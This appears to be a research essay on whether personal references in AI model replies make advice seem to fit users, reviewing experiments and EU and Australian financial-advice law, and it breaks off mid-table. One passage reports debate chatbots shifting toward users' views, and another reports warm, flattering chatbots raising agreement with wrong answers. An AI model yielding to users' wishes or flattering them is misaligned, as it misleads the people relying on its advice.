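People also tend to read confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit known as the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One had given moderate probabilities that matched the results reasonably well, and the other had been overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought he knew more. In the third experiment, his confidence also affected how many of his judgements they thought had been correct.

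People who think reflectively, however, see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, according to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*. Advisers can also seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. A reflective reader might become suspicious of an assistant that described every answer as right for her.

Feedback could correct misplaced confidence, since Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers' reputations form quickly and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. But feedback about whether advice fits a particular person can be misleading. If the woman takes ibuprofen and her knee improves, she will trust the assistant more, even though early kidney damage may cause no symptoms.

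A further difficulty is that language models can have usable information about their own reliability that never reaches the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in three steps.

1. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or to its own answer being true.
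2. They had the model write an explanation of its answer.
3. Participants read the question and explanation, without the probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

The table compares how well the model's confidence and the readers' confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones when the model wrote explanations in its default style. Each score is the chance that a random correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

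| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the explanations to include "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose at each step. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

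Reply B is only 16 words longer than reply A, so its length alone probably matters little. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the long explanations were typically 40 to 80 words longer than the short ones. The models are old and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but readers still see only the text of the answer.

All of this concerns confidence that an answer is true. The participants were answering trivia and exam questions, such as what two carts have in common after they collide, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking. They mostly lacked the knowledge to judge for themselves. When choosing their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. The woman also lacks some of the knowledge she needs, because she knows a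 good deal about herself but not which parts of it matter. She would plausibly take confidence about fit from an assistant's wording as readily as these participants took confidence about truth, but the experiment did not test this.

There is also evidence that fluency alone does not make people trust a language model's text more. In *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than …* (2024), 199 US participants answered three obscure questions using either text from ChatGPT or a website excerpt that Google had selected, and could earn or lose money on each answer. They trusted and relied on the two sources about equally. But the text was fixed, and participants did not know what kind of AI had supplied it, so the experiment left out most of what makes a conversation with an assistant feel personal.

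In medicine, readers may like the AI's answers themselves. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants could not tell doctors' answers from a language model's and preferred the model's. They rated even its low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors'.

### The suspicion that AI overlooks individuals

People have often been more reluctant to accept medical advice when they know it comes from an AI. *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) traces this reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the concern that an AI is less able than a human to account for a person's particular characteristics and circumstances. In an article quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI*, two of the researchers wrote that people see AI care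 as "suited to treat an average patient". A patient can therefore accept that an AI is accurate for most people and still think it would be wrong about her.

Several of their experiments support the explanation. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the care was for someone else, when the AI only supported a human's decision, and when the researchers framed the AI's care as personalized. In a passage quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, Longoni and colleagues write that personalized medicine "reassures consumers that care is tailored to their own unique characteristics". In a summary from NYU's Stern School of Business, Bonezzi recommends that providers enhance the "perceived personalization" of medical AI.

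That advice is reasonable if the care really is personalized. But perceived personalization can be false, which suggests the following argument.

1. Some people hold back from an AI's advice because they think it ignores their circumstances.
2. Presenting the advice as personalized removes this reluctance.
3. An assistant can make advice look personalized without taking the person's circumstances into account.
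4. Cheap cues can therefore remove the reluctance without removing its cause.

Longoni and colleagues' experiments support the first two steps, though they described a form of care as personalized. The models that mentioned a user's old job while explaining GDP show that the third step is possible. It is untested whether the experiments' results carry over from a description of a service to a few words inside a reply. "Given your situation" may be too slight to reassure anybody, or it may reassure more than a description does because it comes with a true detail about the reader. It could also put some readers off. *Tailored to you* (2026) raises the possibility that users find advice less welcome when a model seems to know something about them before they have built any rapport.

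Researchers also disagree about how much the reluctance matters. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the data and showed that people preferred a human only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and that this resistance is one consideration among several. On either reading, someone who already thinks her assistant is better informed than her doctor may have little reluctance for a cue to remove.

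*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated medical advice lower when it was labeled as involving AI, even when the label said that a physician had supervised the AI. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that resistance disappears when an AI only supports a human, although supervising an answer is not quite the same as making the decision. Participants were also taking other people's perspectives, so concern about their own uniqueness is unlikely to explain the whole bias.

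The reluctance can have a real basis. *Lost in digitalization* (2026) argues that data-driven medicine may systematically disregard a patient's psychological make-up, habits and preferences. But feeling unusual is a poor guide to whether a particular answer fits. A woman with an unusual job and tastes may have normal kidneys, and one with undiagnosed kidney disease may feel average. If cues removed the reluctance, both women would be more willing to accept the advice.

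### Citations that few people open

A citation suggests that a source supports the answer, much as a personal detail suggests that the assistant has considered the person's case, but either can appear when this isn't true. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people type in ten questions each and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw answers with no citations, one or five. The citations were small numbers in brackets, and hovering over one revealed a web address. The researchers gave some participants addresses that were relevant to the answer and gave others addresses taken at random from the results for other people's questions.

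Citations raised participants' trust even when they were random, and five citations raised it no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, so for most answers they saw the bracketed numbers but not the sources.

Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. This is puzzling, because the two look identical until the reader hovers over them, and few people did. Random assignment may have left slightly more trusting people in one group. The comparison of zero, one and five citations also treated about 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person, when most participants had given ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

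People who checked citations trusted the answers less. Answers with random citations that participants had checked got an average trust rating of 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations, as if checking had cancelled the benefit of citations. But the experiment does not show that checking lowers trust, because participants chose whether to check, and the researchers had expected those who already doubted an answer to be the ones who did.

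The parallel with personalization is imperfect. A reader who doubts a citation can hover over it and see whether the address is about the wrong subject. A personalized answer leaves the reader worse off in this respect, because the phrase "given your situation" has no link to check.

### Who checks an answer

If a sense of personal relevance makes people check less, cues could do harm even without making the advice more persuasive. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) come closest to testing this in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

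Most participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Of the 199, 82 visited an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Those who trusted chatbots more in general checked less. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. The decision to check seems to depend mainly on the person, which counts against the idea that a phrase in a single reply will stop someone from checking. But a long run of replies that seem personal might still build general trust and so reduce checking later.

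Some participants got a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with this version, after allowing for differences between participants and questions. The evidence is modest (p = 0.03), and the warm version did not clearly reduce the number of questions people got right. Still, the result suggests that a change with no bearing on the facts can affect what people accept, as well as how they feel about the chatbot.

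How hard participants thought a question was for the chatbot had a stronger influence on agreement. The harder they thought it was, the less they agreed, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Uniqueness neglect can be seen as a belief of the same kind, that "which painkiller suits me?" is a hard question for a machine. A reply that mentions the reader's age and her gym could make the question look easier for the chatbot than it is.

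Yazan and colleagues did not vary how personally relevant the answers were, and whether people check advice less when it seems to be about them remains an open question. They might check less because a personal answer can look as though the assistant has already done the checking, or they might check more because they have more reason to be careful about their own kidneys than about which country has the most forest per person.

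Checking also helps only if people look up the right thing. Visiting ordinary websites did not make participants in this experiment more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. Sources on ibuprofen and kidney disease agree much more. But if the woman looks up whether ibuprofen helps a sore knee, she will find that it does. To discover the problem with reply B, she would have to look up who should not take ibuprofen.

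## Experiments with personalised AI assistants

*Personalized to Persuade*, by Yazan and colleagues, provides a fair test of reply B's wording. In conversations with 407 people in the UK, an assistant made the same points to everyone but referred to the user's background in only some conversations. The references made the assistant seem much more personal but no more persuasive, and in one version they made it less persuasive. A larger experiment at Google DeepMind also found little sign that personalization makes people accept more of what an assistant suggests. Both results count against premises 3 and 4, the steps from feeling that a reply is personal to thinking that it applies and then acting on it. This evidence is limited, though, because neither team tested advice that the researchers knew to be right for some participants and wrong for others.

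### The same arguments with and without personal references

Participants in the UK experiment first gave their occupation or field of study, and their hobbies. They then read about Harborview, an invented city with worsening floods. The city is considering StormShield, a set of barriers that adjust themselves using sensors. A group of experts recommends setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Each participant decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

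Participants then put questions to an assistant running on GPT-5.4. It argued to everyone that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same points, which the researchers had written in advance. The researchers randomly varied two features of its wording. In the contextualized versions, the assistant openly tied its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. In the warm versions, it praised the participant's questions and added emojis. Afterwards, participants decided on the budget again and updated their confidence in the experts.

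| Version of the assistant | Seemed to use my background (1–7) | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Switched from approving to rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, generic | 3.89 | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, contextualized | 5.52 | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, generic | 3.86 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, contextualized | 5.74 | 8.2 | 56% |

The last column covers only the people who had approved the budget at first.

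The personal references raised participants' sense that the assistant had used their background by about 1.1 standard deviations. This strongly supports premise 2, at least for cues this explicit. But when the tone was neutral, the contextualized assistant lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the generic one did (95% interval roughly 1 to 14). When the tone was warm, it lowered confidence by about 4 points more, which could be chance. Averaged over both tones, the references had no detectable effect on confidence in the experts. So the finding that personal references reduce persuasion holds only for the neutral assistant. It comes from one experiment with about 100 people per version and needs replication before anyone relies on it.

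Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested. One is dilution, people's tendency to give good evidence less weight when it is mixed with irrelevant details. The contextualized answers were about 21 words longer than the generic ones, which averaged 98 words, and the extra words contained nothing about the budget. Another is suspicion, since tailoring and praise may both have looked like attempts to persuade.

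Neither explanation fits all the results. Personal references added just as many words when the assistant's tone was warm, but they did not reduce persuasion there. And if participants had been suspicious, the assistant that used both praise and personal references should have done worst, yet it came second. The researchers also suggest that references to someone's job or hobbies suit a warm assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one. This explanation fits the results better.

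Dilution might not affect reply B in the same way. A keen gardener can see that gardening has no bearing on a flood budget, but the woman with the sore knee can't so easily see that her age made no difference to her advice, because age often does matter with medicines. She may therefore take "Since you're 62" as a reason for the advice rather than as padding.

Every version of the assistant strongly influenced decisions. Of the people who had approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, while 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. Personal references made no detectable difference to the assistant's influence. With the two tones combined, 59% of people switched to rejecting the budget with the generic assistant and 55% with the contextualized one.

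A rough 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from 15 percentage points lower with the references to 8 points higher. For this task, that rules out inflation as large as the 30 points in the invented example, but not the five points that trials of tailored health messages would suggest.

Trust did not change detectably either. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its arguments. This is another reason not to use trust as a measure of reliance.

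### Five days of relationship advice

A single conversation might be too short for personalization to have much effect. In *Tailored to you*, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day's topic was about relationships, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups.

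- The control group's assistant remembered nothing from one day to the next.
- The memory group's assistant received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- The survey group's assistant received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's work, personality, politics, hobbies and recent life events.

Both personalized assistants were instructed to use information about the user in their suggestions without stating it. For example, an assistant should recommend the library as a good, quiet place to study without saying "you like quiet places". The experiment therefore tests content tailoring with few open cues, nearly the reverse of reply B. Participants still noticed the tailoring, and rated both assistants as clearly more personalized than the control group's.

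The table gives the main differences from the control group in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Felt personalized | +0.67 | +0.79 |
| Would act on today's advice (first day) | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.05 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.17 | +0.10 (could be chance) |

The last two rows come from a task that followed the final conversation. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, and the researchers promised ten cents for each valid use and a two-dollar bonus if all 20 were valid. Anyone who got stuck could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI. Ten were possible, such as resetting a router, and ten were not, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal.

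The personalized groups did not accept detectably more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions on average, but that comparison was exploratory and uncorrected for multiple tests. Even if the effect is real, it is not overreliance, because participants could sensibly copy a suggestion that worked to earn ten cents.

All participants received the same suggestions, with no personal references. The task therefore tests whether days of personalized conversation make people less critical of an AI's generic suggestions afterwards, but it can't show whether personal wording makes an answer seem to fit.

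The most surprising result came on the first day, when both personalized groups rated their willingness to act on that day's advice lower than the control group did. The researchers suggest that users may dislike an assistant that seems to know them too soon. But the memory group's assistant had no memories to draw on that day. It had only the same instructions on how to personalize as the survey group's assistant, and willingness to act was lower by almost as much in the memory group as in the survey group.

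The instructions are therefore a more likely cause than the stored information, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the different prompts may explain the gap. The prompt told the model that it knew so much about the user that very few of its replies should be generic. A model with an empty memory may have responded with forced attempts to personalise its replies from a few messages. According to the published estimates, the survey group had closed about half of the gap with the control group by the fifth day, and the memory group had closed little of it.

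Other attitudes changed with use. In all three groups, participants found the assistant more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, as the days went on. The personalized groups did not change detectably faster. Repeated conversations therefore seem to improve people's opinion of an assistant even without personalization.

### When a chatbot repeats what the user said

Neither experiment isolates echoing, the most obvious cue in reply B. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023) came closer in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*. Over three weeks, 169 people recruited through university noticeboards talked to a chatbot about flossing. If a user told it, "My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss," one version of the chatbot would quote the sentence back the next week, another would paraphrase it ("Last week you said that your teeth hurt"), and a control version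 would refer to the earlier conversation only in general terms.

Participants rated both echoing versions of the chatbot as more intelligent and more engaging than the control. Only paraphrasing significantly raised competence ratings, and only word-for-word quotation made participants more worried that the chatbot was collecting too much personal information. Neither version made them more eager to keep using it. The researchers compared three versions on 11 questions without correcting for the number of tests, so the weaker results, including the one for competence (p = 0.03), may be due to chance.

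Paraphrasing took little intelligence, because software sorted each user's statement into one of a fixed set of meanings and the chatbot replied with a sentence the researchers had written for that meaning. Participants were right that it had registered what they said, but a rating of general competence goes beyond that. In Su's experiment on adherence to a chatbot's advice, trust in competence was the best predictor of following the advice, so paraphrasing might affect reliance through perceived competence. Cox and colleagues did not test this, since they did not ask participants whether the chatbot's remarks suited them.

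A study by Fanny Lalot and Anna-Marie Bertram suggests that personalisation may only weakly increase trust in a chatbot. According to *Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025), participants read sample conversations with an invented chatbot and imagined using it themselves. They rated it as more competent and benevolent when it used the user's name and referred to earlier conversations, but their ratings of its integrity and their overall trust in it were not significantly higher. Competence and integrity mattered more for trust than benevolence did, and of those two, personalisation clearly improved only perceived competence.

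An assistant can also seem to be listening when it repeats people's answers back to them. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice assistant interviewed 15 students about their use of AI, and a researcher then asked them about the experience. Students who praised the assistant's listening pointed to moments when it had paraphrased their answers. Others found stock phrases such as "wow, that's interesting" hollow.

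The researchers also classified all 428 of the assistant's turns. In 27% of them it only acknowledged the student's answer, in 7% it paraphrased the answer, and in just 5% it asked for more detail. So some students felt it was listening even though it seldom tried to find out more. Reply B can give the same impression by repeating the woman's details, but only reply C asks about her kidneys. The study's sample was small, however, the assistant used an old model, and none of the students were seeking advice.

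Personal replies might also help by encouraging users to share facts about themselves. Kern reports that people were more willing to share information with a personalized chatbot. In the DeepMind experiment, personal disclosures in users' messages rose faster in the memory group than in the control group. If a user who feels known mentions her kidney disease, the assistant can give her better advice.

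That benefit may be small. The memory group's extra disclosures were more often opinions and experiences than personal facts, and in the flossing study people did not write longer answers to the chatbots that echoed them. Users also cannot disclose a diagnosis they have not received, whatever cues they are given.

### Personalization that users may not notice

An assistant can adapt to someone without using any cue. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had people debate controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group debated a standard chatbot that took the opposite side. A second group's chatbot also had each participant's demographic details, a short self-description and their opinions on related matters. A third group only read a statement of the opposing view.

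Opinions moved by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale with the standard chatbot, 0.93 with the personalized one and 0.75 with the written statement, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so it doesn't distinguish people the chatbot persuaded from people who moved further from its position.

Jiang and colleagues write that participants could not tell which chatbot they had. Their evidence is indirect. The two groups rated their chatbots as about equally sycophantic, but the paper reports no question asking participants whether their chatbot was personalized. If they are right, giving a model a user's profile does not guarantee that the user will notice the personalization. Earlier researchers had struggled to get participants to notice it, so Yazan and colleagues had their assistant openly state the participant's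 background.

The chatbots in this experiment changed their positions more than the participants did. After the debate, the personalized chatbot had shifted by 1.48 points on average, mostly towards the participant's view, and the standard one by 1.19. The difference between the two chatbots may be due to chance, but the direction of the shift matters for advice because an assistant that yields to a user's wishes could give an answer that suits those wishes better than the user's situation.

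Adaptation may make a chatbot more persuasive even when people don't know about it. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adapting chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 and the ordinary one's at 2.33. Over the whole study, their opinions moved about half a point further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when it adapted than when it didn't.

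This is a very small study, and the adapting chatbot had extra instructions as well as extra data. If the result holds, however, a message fitted to a person can persuade her without seeming personal. Reply B's critics could confuse being fitted with seeming personal, but a message can have either quality without the other. The adapting chatbot also asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68% of its replies compared with 92% for the ordinary one. Wei and colleagues do not know whether that made it more persuasive. If it did, an assistant that asks about a user's kidneys could seem less convincing than one that just tells her what to take.

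### Personalized politics and marketing

Most research on personalized language models concerns persuasion, and the results conflict. The table summarizes four studies as Yazan et al. and *Tailored to you* describe them.

| Study | What the model personalized | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues (2024) | Marketing, political and health messages, matched to traits such as personality or ideology | More persuasive than messages without personalization, with effects on willingness to pay or donate |
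| Salvi and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4's arguments in debates on political topics | More persuasive than human opponents |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Political arguments for about 77,000 people, using demographic details or initial attitudes | Little or no benefit, and less than from changes to the model's training or rhetorical strategy |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | Political conversations, using participants' stated preferences | Seemed the most effective strategy in three experiments, but showed no significant benefit in a fourth with an unpersonalized comparison group |

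The findings conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons. Beating a human opponent shows that a personalized model is persuasive, but isolating the effect of personalization requires comparing the model with and without the personal information. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, personalization looked powerful until they added participants who did not receive it. Earlier successes may therefore partly reflect how persuasive language models are without personalization.

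The kind of personal information probably matters as well. Teeny and Matz argue that demographic details will not help if people do not care much about them, and that personality or moral values should work better. That would fit the contrast between the results of Matz and colleagues and those of Hackenburg and colleagues. Salvi and colleagues found that personalization helped with weak and moderate opinions but not with strong ones. The woman with the sore knee has no strong opinion about painkillers, so this finding is more worrying for her than the average result.

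Even so, persuasion on public issues is weak evidence about whether an answer seems to apply to someone. A question such as whether schools should track children concerns everyone, and the researchers score only how far people move towards one side. Someone who changes her mind on such a question has not misjudged her own circumstances, but whether she should follow advice about ibuprofen depends on them.

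Personalizing a political message also tends to change its substance. A model that knows someone is religious may give her a religious argument that it wouldn't give somebody else. If she finds it more convincing, that may be because the argument fits her values. Reply B gives the same advice as reply A, so any extra acceptance would have to come from the wording.

Marketing is closer to advice, because whether to buy a product depends on the buyer. But people are usually the judges of what they like, so an experimenter who finds that a personalised message makes them willing to pay more can't say that paying more is a mistake. The successes and failures of microtargeting (fitting persuasive messages to individuals) therefore don't settle what would happen with advice.

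### What the null results can show

To detect when someone accepts advice that does not fit her, researchers need a question whose right answer depends on the person, and they need to know the right answer for her. The table compares the tasks in these experiments with the ibuprofen question.

| What participants judged | Does the right answer depend on the person? | Did the researchers know the right answer? |
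|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve Harborview's flood budget | No | No, by design there was none |
| Which uses of a paperclip are possible | No | Yes |
| Whether to act on relationship advice | Yes | No |
| Which side to take on a public issue | No | No |
| How intelligent or competent a chatbot is | No | No |
| Whether to take ibuprofen for a sore knee | Yes | Yes |

None of the experiments has a yes in both columns. Harborview's budget fit every participant to the same degree, so the results can't be used to calculate inflation. The same is true of the paperclip, because no participant could slice bread with one.

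The relationship conversations came closest to testing this. Advice to confront a friend may suit one person and harm another, and participants said each day whether they would act on the advice they had heard. But the researchers had no independent way to tell whether the advice was good for each person, so when willingness to act fell in the personalized groups, people may have been rejecting either helpful or unhelpful advice. The measure also recorded only what people intended to do, not what they did.

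Personal wording is unlikely to make people much more credulous in general, at least when an assistant mentions someone's background only once per answer. Yazan and colleagues raised perceived personalization by more than a standard deviation and found no detectable increase in trust, persuasion or reliance. A general increase in credulity should appear on any topic, including flood budgets.

The other version depends on a more specific belief. The woman may think, "It knows I'm 62, so it must have checked that this is safe for someone like me." This makes sense only if the answer could be different for someone else. A participant who reads a gardening analogy has no reason to think the assistant checked whether the flood budget is right for gardeners. So the experiments barely test this second version, which premise 3 depends on.

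When people already rely heavily on an assistant that gives no cue, any extra effect of the cue is also harder to see and perhaps less important. More than half of the budget's supporters gave up their position after talking to the plain assistant. *Tailored to you* cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. If most people would act on an incomplete answer anyway, removing "given your situation" would prevent few mistakes.

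### The missing experiment

Researchers could settle the matter with written cases like the one about the sore knee and kidney disease, varying both the cue and whether the advice fits.

1. The researchers choose perhaps ten everyday questions about health and money. For each, they write one piece of standard advice and one decisive fact that makes it wrong. Advice to put spare savings into a share fund, for example, is wrong for someone who needs the money in six months.
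2. Participants read a case for each question and imagine that it is their own. A random half of the cases include the decisive fact among several harmless details.
3. They read an assistant's advice. A random half of the answers mention two of the harmless details and add a phrase such as "given your situation". The other half contain neutral words of the same length, so that dilution cannot explain a difference.
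4. They decide whether to follow the advice and earn money for decisions that are right for the case. They then rate how likely it is that the advice holds for that case.
5. Only at the end do they say how personal the answers seemed, because asking earlier could make them suspicious of the cue.

The cases without the decisive fact are as important as the others. Without them, researchers could not tell whether a cue makes people worse at recognising a bad fit or just readier to accept everything. A measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two things apart, separates these possibilities:

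d′ = z(share accepting when it fits) − z(share accepting when it does not)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, and a higher d′ means that people are better at telling advice that fits from advice that does not. Suppose that without a cue, people accept 60% of the advice that fits and 30% of the advice that does not, which gives a d′ of 0.78. If a cue raised these shares to 70% and 40%, d′ would still be 0.78, because people would accept more advice of both kinds but be just as good at telling them apart. If the cue raised the shares to 70% and 55%, d′ would drop to 0.40, and people would have become worse at noticing when advice does not fit.

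The same data could test two ways personalization might work. If a cue acts as a shortcut to trust, acceptance should rise whether or not the advice fits. If it makes people think harder, acceptance should fall when the advice does not fit, but only among people who know why the decisive fact matters. The researchers could tell a random half of the participants beforehand that ibuprofen can harm damaged kidneys, placing this within a longer text about medicines. The participants who were not told would represent people like the woman with the sore knee.

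The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in mistaken acceptances, the researchers would need about 1,400 judgements of badly fitting advice with the cue and another 1,400 without it. They could detect a rise from 30% to 60% with about 40 of each, so a null result from a small sample would rule out only a large effect. Since each participant would judge several cases, the larger experiment might take well under 1,000 people, though repeated judgements from one person provide less information than judgements from different people.

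Personalisation cues might have less effect in imagined cases than in real life, because someone who reads about another person's kidneys may not feel that an answer is about her, however often it uses "you". Longoni and colleagues found that people's resistance to medical AI disappeared when the care was for somebody else, so participants may not have the concern that the cues are supposed to relieve.

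A second experiment could use participants' real circumstances and a low-stakes question with a checkable answer. Participants might bring an electricity bill and ask which tariff is cheapest for them. The researchers could work out the right answer from each bill and give everyone the same recommendation, with or without references to the person's home and family. They could not randomise whether the recommendation was right for a participant, but randomising the personal references would be enough to measure how much they inflate perceived applicability.

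Yazan and colleagues cite two related experiments as examples of how hard it is to get participants to notice personalization. Qin and colleagues (2024) studied personalization in AI-generated health advice, measuring trust and adoption, and Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) studied language models as personalized financial advisers. Yazan and colleagues also describe a third study, in which explanations matched to people's own criteria for a decision raised agreement with an AI's advice in two of three tasks. However, that study changed the content of the explanations, while reply B changes only the wording.

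Most of the materials for a proper test already exist. Bean and colleagues gave members of the public written medical cases with known answers and let them consult a language model. Yazan and colleagues' phrase about the user's background reliably makes an assistant seem personal. Researchers would have to combine the two and add cases in which the advice is wrong.

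## Financial regulation and advice that only seems personal

Financial regulators dealt with advice like reply B before AI assistants existed. An adviser can tell a customer that a standard product is right for her without having looked at her finances. Firms that give personal advice owe their customers more than firms that give general information, so lawmakers had to define what makes advice personal. In the EU and Australia, advice can count as personal solely because of how the firm presents it.

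### Two legal tests

Under EU law, a firm gives investment advice when it makes a personal recommendation. *Article 9 of the Commission Regulation* (2018), part of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, covers recommendations "based on a consideration of the circumstances of that person" and those merely "presented as suitable for that person". Suppose a bank recommends Fund X to every customer, but writes to one, "Since you're 62 and want a steady income, Fund X makes sense for your situation." The bank has presented the fund as suitable for that customer without considering anyone's circumstances.

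The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains how to apply this definition in its *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023). The briefing is not binding, but it shows what national regulators expect. Under it, regulators should consider how a reasonable observer would see a recommendation, even if software produced it. Saying "People like you tend to buy this product" can be enough to present a product as suitable. Telling a customer which of her circumstances led the firm to contact her is very likely to count too. A disclaimer is unlikely to help a firm that has also said its product would suit the customer's needs.

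A firm also can't escape the definition by ignoring relevant information it has collected, if the customer could reasonably expect the firm to use it. But ESMA says that someone who gave a bank her details to get a mortgage can't assume the bank consults them when she later buys shares online without advice.

Under section 766B of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001*, advice on a financial product is personal if the provider has considered at least one of the customer's objectives, financial situation and needs. It is also personal if "a reasonable person might expect the provider to have considered" one of them. All other advice on financial products is general.

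The "presented as suitable" test concerns whether the advice seems to fit the customer, which is close to perceived applicability, while the Australian test concerns whether the adviser seems to have taken her into account, which is closer to perceived personalization.

### The Westpac calls

Between 2013 and 2016, the Australian bank Westpac ran a campaign to persuade customers to move their superannuation (retirement savings) from other providers into their existing Westpac accounts. The campaign brought in almost A$650 million. The financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued Westpac over calls to 14 customers. The High Court of Australia's *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2021) describes one of these calls, which went roughly as follows.

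1. The caller said it was a "quick courtesy call" and warned that it "won't take into account your personal financial needs".
2. The caller asked what the customer saw as the main benefits of combining the accounts. The customer mentioned lower fees and easier management.
3. The caller replied that these were the two main reasons Westpac's clients combined their accounts.
4. The caller offered to move the money during the call, and asked only for the customer's tax file number.

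The callers did not mention that leaving another fund could mean paying a penalty or losing insurance. Either could be decisive, like kidney disease in the ibuprofen case.

Both sides accepted that Westpac's callers had not considered the customers' circumstances, so the case depended on whether a customer might reasonably have expected them to. A judge of the Federal Court of Australia (2018) found that the advice was general. On appeal, three judges of the Federal Court of Australia (2019) held that it was personal, and the High Court unanimously agreed. Westpac's licences did not allow it to give personal advice. It had also failed to act in the customers' best interests and to give them the written statement that personal advice requires.

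The High Court judges looked at the warning in the context of the whole call. The callers gave it once, at the start, then asked customers about their goals and confirmed that those goals were sensible. They did not encourage anyone to get personal advice before deciding. The judges also thought "might expect" was a low standard, since it requires only a reasonable possibility.

Westpac argued that goals such as saving on fees were too generic for anyone to think the advice was personal. The judges answered that a goal shared by most people is still the individual customer's goal. They also rejected the argument that Westpac's callers plainly knew too little about customers' finances, because considering a single goal is enough to make advice personal. Advice can therefore be legally personal even when it misses a decisive fact about the customer.

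The judges' account of what customers would infer is close to premise 3. They concluded that a reasonable person would have inferred from the calls that Westpac had considered her goals and that nothing else needed considering. But this is a legal finding, and the judges did not have to establish what the 14 customers actually believed. The first judge had reached the opposite conclusion from the same calls about what a reasonable person would expect.

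### Do customers understand the warning?

ASIC had already commissioned research on what consumers understand. For ASIC's *Financial advice* (2019), Whereto Research held four group discussions and 34 interviews, and surveyed 2,545 adults online. The survey oversampled people who had recently received or considered financial advice, and the researchers weighted the results to match the Australian population.

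Survey participants read two scenarios. In the first, they have inherited $35,000 and phone their bank. An employee warns them that his advice will not consider their objectives, finances or needs. They tell him that they overspend and have credit card debt, and he says that the bank usually recommends a term deposit to customers with a lump sum. In the second scenario, an adviser at their pension fund asks about their income, contributions and attitude to risk, then recommends a riskier investment option based on their answers.

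| What participants called the advice | Kai's general advice | The adviser's personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 14% | 19% |
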